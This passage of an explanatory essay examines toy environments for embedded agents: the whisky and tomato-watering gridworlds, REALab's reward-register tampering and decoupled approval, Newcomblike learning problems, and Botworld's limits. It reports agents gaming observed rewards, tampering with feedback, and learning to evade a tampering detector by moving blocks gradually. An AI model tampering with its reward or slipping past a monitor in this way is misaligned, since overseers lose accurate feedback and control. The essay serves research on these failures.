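Later versions change what the whisky does. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the environment replaces 90 per cent of a drunk agent's actions with random ones and leaves its exploration rate unchanged. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also randomises 90 per cent of the actions, and describes the whisky to the agent only as an item worth 5. This makes the task suitable for agents without an exploration rate, but the whisky no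 longer changes anything inside the agent, only which actions the environment carries out.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the 2017 worlds as text to four language models from 2025, without telling them the goal or the rewards. The models averaged between 43.8 and 47.9 on the whisky task, against an estimated maximum of about 45, and Çağatan and Zhao call the task nearly solved. That may be too generous, because an average doesn't show whether a model went around the whisky or drank it and still reached the gold. The average above the supposed maximum adds to this doubt. Language models also lack the kind of exploration rate that the whisky was designed to change, so the task is a weak test of self-modification in them.

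### A reward the agent can pick up

In another of the 2017 worlds, the agent can alter its own observations. It earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and putting a bucket on its head makes them all look watered. Leike and colleagues trained agents there with two learning algorithms, and both agents learned to use the bucket. In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao tested GPT-5-mini without any training on the task, and it averaged 13.3 on the visible reward but only 3.4 on a hidden score for plants that were actually watered. They also trained smaller models on the visible reward in some of the other worlds, which widened the gap between the two scores.

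The bucket works only because a designer wrote a special rule for it. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wanted tampering to follow from the ordinary physics of the world. Ramana Kumar had earlier worked on the Botworld robot, and Botworld's registers inspired the design. REALab is a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent walks around collecting apples. Each register is a pair of blocks on the floor, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. A program called the feedback provider writes the agent's reward by moving one of the blocks, and the agent reads the number after the world has advanced one step.

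In the meantime the agent may have pushed a block or picked it up. Moving the block that the provider adjusts falsifies one reading, and moving the other one falsifies all later readings. If *D* is the true feedback, *K* is what the agent asked about and *S* is the state of the world, the agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1})$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that *c* returns *D* unchanged. In REALab the physics determines *c*, and the agent's actions affect it through *S*.

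The same team tested several learners in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). In their main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10, and averaged over 5,000 episodes:

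| Learner | What it learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, not embedded | True reward, sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | The same, minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | A rating of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | A rating of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

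The learner in the first row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a baseline for accidental moves. The standard learner with its reward in the blocks ignored the apples and carried the blocks around.

The tampering detector shows that a safeguard can pass a test on one agent and still fail on another. The detector, a neural network, ended the episode when it estimated that tampering was likely. On a previously unseen standard agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against it learned to move first one block and then the other, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

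Approval learners maximise only their next rating, which already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. They have no incentive to cross the room to a block, but they use one if they happen to pass it. Decoupled approval removes this incentive too. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one and asks for a rating of the other.

Suppose gathering an apple deserves a rating of 1, and moving a block deserves 0 but adds 50 to whatever number the blocks show. An ordinary approval learner reads 1 after gathering and 50 after moving the block. A decoupled learner that performs each action half the time adds 25 on average to the rating of either one, since what it does is independent of what it asks about. The averages are 26 for gathering and 25 for moving, so gathering keeps its lead. For a policy π that the learner improves by small changes, the expected change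 is proportional to

$$E[(\delta+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)]=E[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(k)]+E[c]\;E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

Here *k* is the action it asks about, δ is the true rating and *c* is now the amount that tampering adds. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one, so tampering cancels out on average.

The argument fails if the amount added depends on which action the agent asks about. It also needs a supervisor who can rate actions accurately. In the experiments, a network already trained on the true reward provided the ratings, which gave the agent a lot of help.

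The tampering rates also depend on how far the blocks are from the apples. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust this distance because agents that never came near the blocks didn't discover that they could tamper. A low rate can therefore mean either that an agent has no incentive to tamper or that it never discovered it could.

### Payoffs that depend on the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), let the environment read the agent's policy but not change it. Their example is a self-driving car. If it drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same way every day, and caution looks good. But once they know it always gives way, they cut in front of it. The car's payoff therefore depends on how likely it is to be cautious as well as on what it does that day.

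Their version of Newcomb's problem shows what this does to a learner. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p* and both boxes otherwise. The opaque box contains 10 with the same probability *p*, and the transparent box always contains 5. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{one box: }10p\qquad\text{both boxes: }10p+5$$

and the policy as a whole earns

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

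The best policy is to take one box every time and earn 10. But a learner that estimates the value of each action finds that, at any given *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more. It therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers *p* and the payoff of each action. At *p* = 0 the learner earns 5 and has no reason to change, since taking one box would earn nothing.

Bell and colleagues proved a general result about learners that estimate the values of actions, as Q-learning and SARSA do. Suppose such a learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and it eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest. Then it can settle only on a policy that decision theorists call ratifiable, which means that every action in it is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable in this problem, so more training won't make the learner settle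 on it.

A ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change smoothly with the policy, but the learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and earns 10 if Death is in the other city. Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its favourite action except when exploring can't settle on this policy, because it always favours one city.

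A softmax learner can settle on a randomized policy, because it chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *q*, Aleppo earns 10 − 5*q* on average and Damascus earns 10*q*, which are equal at *q* = 2/3. They ran at least 20,000 trials at each setting, and the learner reliably found this policy if the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. But in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1, it kept changing its policy. Bell and colleagues suspect that it never settles there but couldn't prove it.

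An earlier experiment seems to contradict the result on Newcomb's problem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that ordinary learners learn to make the choice with the highest expected utility, which is normally to take one box. The results probably differ because of what the predictor knows. If it foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, one-boxing usually comes with a full box, and a learner can learn this from its rewards. But the contents of the box on any given day are independent of the action if the predictor knows only the probabilities.

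The learner would do better here in Botworld. Botworld has no built-in source of randomness, so a robot must calculate its random choices from numbers in its registers, and a robot that inspects those registers can repeat the calculation. A sufficiently fast Omega would therefore predict the action itself and not just its probability. A learning robot that sometimes took only one box would find that box full each time, and would learn to one-box.

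Other work gives the environment more access to the agent or tries different learners. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment can run the agent on a history that never happened. One example rewards the agent for ignoring its past rewards. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent acts as it would have if all those rewards had been zero, and −1 otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies learners that plan for the worst case. It returns to Newcomb's problem and argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the problem's causal structure.

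### How much of the learner is in the world

In all these worlds, some of what makes the agent work remains out of reach:

| World | What the environment can reach | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Whisky and gold, 2017 | The exploration rate | The learned values, the learning rule and the reward |
| Miles's test worlds | The exploration rate, the table, the actions and the sensors | The reward signal and the inner workings of each sensor and action |
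| REALab | The feedback and the measurements behind it | The agent's network and its learning algorithm |
| Bell and colleagues' problems | The policy, which it can read but not change | Everything the agent stores or computes |
| Botworld | The robot's whole machine, which others can read or destroy | The rules and the scoring |

Miles's definition would allow the environment to replace a whole brain, but the experiments change only a few of its parts.

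The protected parts make the experiments possible. A Q-learning robot in Botworld would have to multiply and compare estimates using programs built from four instructions, and finish before its ticks ran out. Its table would take up register space, and any robot that inspected the learner could see which action it currently preferred. A single programming error would erase both the table and the learning rule.

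A designer could instead run the learner on an outside computer and copy its choices into the robot's output register. The learner would then be as easy to train as the agents in the other worlds, but this setup would restore the Cartesian boundary. In the Precommitment game, this learner would fail for the same reason as AIXItl, however long it trained.

Miles suggests moving further in Botworld's direction by building brains, sensors and modifications on top of a simple virtual machine. Each agent would be a region of code, as in Core War, and researchers would do most of their analysis in the simpler model before compiling the learner into machine code for closer study. He points out that somebody would first have to choose the machine language, which is not easy.

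## Judging what a result in a toy world shows

Moving more of an agent onto the grid makes a toy world a better model of an embedded agent, but how much a result there proves still depends on the claim. The same five-step game can refute one claim and provide almost no evidence for another. The table lists four kinds of claim, starting with the kind a small grid supports best.

| Claim | Example from Botworld | Test |
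|---|---|---|
| A general claim is false | AIXItl is not the best program within its limits once it runs inside the world | The general claim covers the game, and the failure follows from the rules |
| An obstacle that somebody has proved looks like this | A robot refuses to install a harmless successor | The game meets every condition of the proof |
| One theory does better than another | A robot that pays the driver earns more than one that leaves | Each theory determines its own robot's choices, and the result doesn't depend on which games the designer picked |
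| Agents outside the toy world will behave this way | A real machine will lose out because of how it computes | The cause exists outside too, and nothing that the toy world omits would cancel it |

### Counterexamples and illustrations

A single exception refutes a general claim, however artificial the exception is. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (Soares, 2014) uses the Precommitment game to challenge the claim that AIXItl is superior to every other program with the same limits on length and time. The game refutes that claim for agents inside the world. People might take the claim from Hutter's theorem, but the theorem is narrower, as a reader later pointed out, and the game does not refute it.

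A counterexample in a simple world refutes a general claim as well as one in a complex world. The copying environment that Wyeth and Hutter used has only two actions and one bit of reward, but it refutes the claim that joint AIXI's predictor learns every simple environment whatever the actions are.

When a toy world serves as an illustration, the proof establishes the result and the game makes it visible. However, the game may show a different effect from the one proved. Suppose a Botworld robot could build a harmless successor but passes instead. The cause might be the Löbian obstacle, a proof search that ran out of ticks, or a crash that emptied the robot's registers, and all three look the same on the grid. A faster processor would help to rule out a shortage of ticks, but the designer would still need the proof to know that no speed is enough.

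There must also be a proof that the obstacle exists. Researchers studied reflective AIXI because they presumed that joint AIXI fails, but Wyeth and Hutter later proved mixed results on whether it does. A vivid game about joint AIXI would have made the assumption more persuasive without adding evidence for it.

### Comparing decision theories

A reader of *Exploring Botworld* proposed testing decision theories by putting two robots into partly random scenarios and seeing which scored higher. One would follow causal decision theory and the other timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory. The reply was that anyone who could program each theory's choice could probably work out the scores by hand.

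In the hitchhiker game, for example, a designer writing the functional robot has to compare a policy of paying, which earns $10, with a policy of leaving, which earns $1. Those are also the scores the game will produce, so running it would provide no new evidence about the theories, though it could expose a mistake in the designer's work, such as a missing shield.

Random scenarios add another problem. Suppose a fraction *f* of drivers predict the robot's choice, and the rest drop the $10 item for everyone. A robot that always pays earns 10. A robot that always leaves earns

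$$f\cdot 1+(1-f)\cdot 11=11-10f$$

Always paying does better than always leaving if *f*, the fraction of drivers who are predictors, is more than a tenth, and worse if it is less, so the designer decides which policy wins by choosing *f*. Functional decision theory recommends paying only the predictors, which earns 11 − *f* and so never does worse than always leaving. A robot that did this would have to tell the two kinds of driver apart and work out what follows from the difference, and nobody in the discussion knew how to program such reasoning in general.

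Running agents is more useful when nobody can work out the result in advance. Bell and colleagues used simulation to find a learner that never seemed to settle in rock-paper-scissors, and simulation also revealed the cycles among Core War programs. Both cases involve long histories or many competing programs, whereas most Botworld games involve one or two robots and a few steps.

### From the grid to other agents

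Soares called the Precommitment game sharp rather than realistic, and he used HeatingUp to connect it to physical machines. Real computers give off heat, which supports the modest prediction that a machine unable to control its side effects will sometimes lose to somebody who measures them.

Soares conceded that such situations may be rare. Botworld provides no way to estimate how rare, because a designer places every robot by hand. To find out, researchers would have to study real machines and the people or programs that deal with them.

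### What Botworld leaves out

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in their technical report that Botworld has a Cartesian boundary, because robot parts are fundamental objects and registers have no smaller components. A robot is therefore either whole or in pieces, and it never wears out or loses half a register. Results from Botworld can't show how an agent would work out which part of the world it is, or how it would cope with gradual damage. Because a Botworld robot that wants items will never discover that items consist of something else, the results also can't show how an agent would handle what *Embedded Agency* calls an ontological crisis, in which it discovers that the world, or even its own goal, doesn't fit the concepts it has been using.

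Botworld also has no memory errors, although Soares and Fallenstein's first example against Cartesian agents was heat that causes errors in an agent's memory. A register in Botworld changes only when the rules or the robot's own machine write to it. In the discussion of AIXI, Soares argued that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with its learning code, because it assumes it will keep acting like AIXI. It might learn to prevent the damage if every such error happened to lower its rewards, but he thought that would be a miraculous coincidence. Testing this in Botworld would require a new rule that introduces memory errors.

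*Embedded Agency* describes another problem that arises only when hardware can fail. An agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because a damaged agent would do other harmful things. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the paths. Some people hope that uncertainty about hardware will help agents reason about actions they won't take, but a toy world with perfect hardware can't show whether it does.

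Botworld allows only a few kinds of leak, all named in its rules. Inspecting a robot takes a turn and is visible to everyone in the square, whereas a physical computer gives off heat whether or not anyone measures it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a real AI could seldom gain from choosing its pattern of waste heat, since the effects are usually too unpredictable, but that it would still have to make sure these leaks didn't affect its goals. Botworld leaves out this problem and keeps the easier one, in which other agents might read an agent's source code. A robot that handles inspection well might therefore still fail to handle leaks that the rules don't include.

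The rules of physics are also known and fit in one Haskell file, so a robot with large enough registers can store them. In a two-square game, it may even have room for a description of everything except itself. This removes much of the difficulty an agent faces from being smaller than its world.

Known physics also makes Botworld a poor place to judge an agent's prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Soares accepted that AIXI learns very well given its prior, but doubted that the prior was the right one. He thought he could be convinced that the real universe is uncomputable, in which case none of AIXI's hypotheses would describe it exactly. Botworld's laws are a fairly short program, and AIXI's prior gives more weight to short programs. If AIXI learned those laws quickly, that would be little evidence of how it would do in a world whose laws nobody had written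 down.

Values and scores in Botworld come from outside the world, and no command can change an item's value, so Botworld can't show whether an agent would tamper with its reward, as the agents in REALab did. It also can't show whether a low score is bad. One reader compared the failures that Soares described to the way some nuclear reactors become less reactive as they heat up, which is a failure only if the reactor was meant to be a bomb. The Precommitment game shows that AIXItl misses $100, but some people might still prefer a powerful machine that can't rewrite itself.

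Serious planning and theorem proving are too slow to run. A designer can give a simulated processor any speed, but a real computer has to execute every tick. If a robot tried every string of 100 binary digits as a proof, checking all 1.3 × 10^30 or so candidates at a billion per second would take roughly 40 trillion years. Better search methods exist, but a Botworld robot would need them written in its own small language. The available results therefore concern ideal agents with unlimited time, or programs with hand-coded choices. They don't show how well a reasoning agent would do under realistic limits.

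### A boundary that can break

Soares and Fallenstein defended Botworld by arguing that its boundary can be broken, and that this matters more than whether the boundary exists. Real computers have a similar boundary most of the time. Somebody could change the contents of a memory chip by heating it with a desk lamp, but this seldom happens. An advanced AI would presumably make sure that its boundary held for some period, and reason in the ordinary Cartesian way during that period. Botworld's robots face a simple version of this task, because other robots may destroy them.

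This is a good defence of negative results but a much weaker one of positive results. One breach, however crude, is enough to refute a theory said to guarantee success in every environment. But a robot that copes with inspection and attack has coped with only two kinds of breach. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their model is "not realistic, but it is simple to reason about", and that success in Botworld is presumably not a good sign that a theory can handle everything a real embedded agent would face.

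Botworld's designers also hoped that results would carry over to a less artificial world. They tried to design Botworld so that it could be built out of a lower-level system such as the Game of Life. A theory applied to Botworld should then be easy to apply to the Life version.

Such a version should be possible, because Life can run any program, but it would be enormous. A Botworld square can hold any number of robots, so for a game with 20 robots on a 10-by-10 grid, each of the 100 squares would need a block of Life cells with room for all 20. That is space for 2,000 robots in total. Signals in Life travel at most one cell per step, so one Botworld step would take many Life steps.

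If nothing ever disturbs the blocks, each Botworld grid corresponds to one pattern of cells, and every result about scores carries over. AIXItl would still earn at most $1 in the Precommitment game. But this version would have the same omissions as the original, so it would add no support for the result. For example, the robots still couldn't lose half a register, because no Botworld rule would produce the pattern of cells for that.

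The Life version would be a harder test if stray gliders could reach the blocks. Beer calculated that random surroundings nearly always destroy a glider at once, and a robot made of millions of cells might be just as fragile. A stray glider might also change a register in a way that no Botworld command allows. Soares's argument would then have a gap, because AIXItl might be able to rewrite its own registers by sending a glider.

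The theory would also need translating. "Robot" and "register" would refer to patterns of cells, and somebody would have to decide when a damaged pattern still counts as a robot. *Embedded Agency* lists moving between levels of description as an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein's hope is therefore reasonable for a sealed copy of Botworld, but they gave no argument that covers an exposed one.

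### When a simple model gives understanding

Physicists and economists also learn from models they know to be false. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, define a toy model as an extremely simple and highly idealised model of a phenomenon. On their account, a scientist understands the phenomenon through the model if the model explains it and the scientist grasps the model. A how-actually explanation identifies the real causes, at least approximately, while a how-possibly explanation identifies causes that could have produced the phenomenon.

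A model of the Sun and a single planet can give a how-actually explanation of the planet's orbit. It ignores the other planets, but scientists can use Newtonian mechanics to add them and correct the result. Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model "embedded" if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory like this one, and "autonomous" otherwise. This use of "embedded" is unrelated to embedded agents.

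In Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and an agent moves to an empty place if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. The colours separate after a few rounds, even if the agents would rather live in a mixed city. The model leaves out income and education, and it is autonomous, meaning that no well-confirmed theory describes how to add them. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model shows how segregation could arise without openly racist attitudes, but does not explain why it arose in Chicago.

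Botworld is also autonomous, in that designers have no confirmed theory of embedded agents they could use to add heat or wear and correct the results. Mathematical logic does support some of the proofs about its robots. The Precommitment game gives a how-possibly explanation in which a very powerful learner earns less than a fixed list of instructions because the payoff depends on how the learner computes. The game doesn't show that any actual system fails for this reason.

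Reutlinger and colleagues defend how-possibly explanations against the criticism that they have little value. Such explanations can correct a belief about what is possible, as Schelling's model does. They can also lead to better models. For example, in one model of incomes, agents without preferences or expectations exchange money much as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. A later version, in which agents keep part of their money in each exchange, fits the data on incomes better. Botworld similarly influenced REALab. Finally, how-possibly explanations can be used for teaching, which is close to Soares's purpose for Botworld.

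Making a model more realistic can make it harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues mention a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, based on data about real young people. It has fewer false assumptions than Schelling's model, but researchers can hardly grasp it. Adding heat, wear and memory errors to Botworld might have the same effect. Even now, a person can follow the rules of a small game much more easily than a long robot program.

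Schelling modelled segregation, which already existed. Botworld had little to explain, because in 2014 agents that reason about rewriting themselves were mostly hypothetical. *Talk about toy models* (2017) argues that toy models can still serve important purposes without representing anything. Its example is the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls that all move one place at each step and change colour when they cross certain marks. The colours can appear to mix permanently, but the rule is reversible and the starting pattern always returns. The ring is useful for thinking about irreversible behaviour whether or not any real gas resembles it. The Precommitment game can likewise refute a claim about all environments without resembling any real one.

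*It's not a game* argues instead that toy models can be accurate representations if people interpret them properly. Such models are less precise than complex models but more general. Soares's argument about heat needs an interpretation of this kind, in which Omega's check of eight registers stands for any situation where the payoff depends on how an agent computes. People should choose the interpretation before they see the result, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the model look accurate.

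### Changing one rule

Some philosophers treat an idealisation as a true statement that the missing factor makes no difference. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that this works for Schelling's model, which leaves out income, because nobody can simply assume that income has no effect on segregation. They mention a referee's suggestion that the model's robustness, meaning that its conclusion survives changes to its assumptions, might help.

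Anyone can run the same check on a Botworld game by writing down the conclusion, changing one rule and working through the game again. The conclusion tested here is that AIXItl, with its output connected only to register 2, earns at most $1 per round in the Precommitment game.

| Change | Does the conclusion survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Omega's cargo is worth $1,000 | Yes | AIXItl still can't get it |
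| An error costs one turn and leaves the registers intact | Yes | AIXItl still can't write to the registers that Omega reads |
| The game lasts six steps, and Omega has exactly two shields | No | Rob can use up the shields, destroy Omega in step 4 and go home with $101 |
| Omega simulates Rob accurately instead of reading its registers | No | AIXItl can win by issuing the right commands |
| AIXItl's output controls all the registers | No | A winning output exists |

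The extra step breaks the result by accident, and a third shield repairs it. The last two changes matter more because they confirm that AIXItl loses because of how it is wired. Soares himself wrote that poor performance should not be surprising when an agent can't control an output that matters. Stated this way, the result is very secure but less striking.

HeatingUp is less secure. Soares assumed an Omega that defects whenever Rob is hot. One reader suggested that Rob could run hot in every round but cooperate most of the time, so that its temperature no longer revealed its choice. Suppose Omega then ignores the temperature and responds only to the fraction *e* of rounds in which Rob exploits. If Omega cooperates, the average payoffs are

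$$\text{Rob: }2+e\qquad\qquad\text{Omega: }2-2e$$

Omega earns 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate as long as *e* is below one half. At *e* = 0.4, Rob earns 2.4, more than the 2 it would earn by staying cool and cooperating. AIXItl is always hot, so it could use this strategy without rewriting itself, although the reader thought AIXItl might never discover it.

The reader also pointed out that Omega might keep defecting to punish Rob for hiding its decisions. The reply was that Omega openly follows its rule in the original game, and that other versions may well have other solutions. So a hot machine loses against an Omega committed to its rule, but not necessarily against one that adapts.

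The five-and-ten problem gives a more complicated result. In the standard version, the agent takes the ten unless it finds the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant changed this rule so that the agent searches for any proofs about its payoffs, shortest first. It then takes the ten, because a direct proof that five leads to five and ten leads to ten is very short. But they also considered a universe that behaves the same way and is harder to predict. The direct proof is longer there, while the spurious one barely lengthens, so the agent finds the spurious one first. Changing one rule at a time can therefore give false reassurance, because a second change may bring the obstacle back, and researchers can test only the changes they think of.

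### What people did with Botworld after 2014

Most of the visible activity dates from the year MIRI released Botworld. Version 1.1 added four games, and Soares promised posts about two of them. The post on the Precommitment game appeared that year, but the one on the Self-destruction game apparently never did.

In the largest later project, Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build a robot that rewrites itself, but they did not finish it. Botworld also influenced REALab and was a point of comparison in a forum post about designing simpler worlds.

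Beyond that, there is little sign that people ran MIRI's *Botworld*. One public copy contains setup instructions and an example game, but no published releases. A reader of the original announcement later asked whether there were any follow-ups or forks, and nobody seems to have answered. No published game appears to include a robot that works out for itself how to benefit from reading another robot's program.

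This record fits Soares's plan to keep Botworld as an explanatory tool. It also means that the evidence for Botworld's value as a research tool is mainly its designers' testimony. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that it had already given them a deeper understanding of theories of self-modifying agents, but such private use leaves little evidence that outsiders could check.
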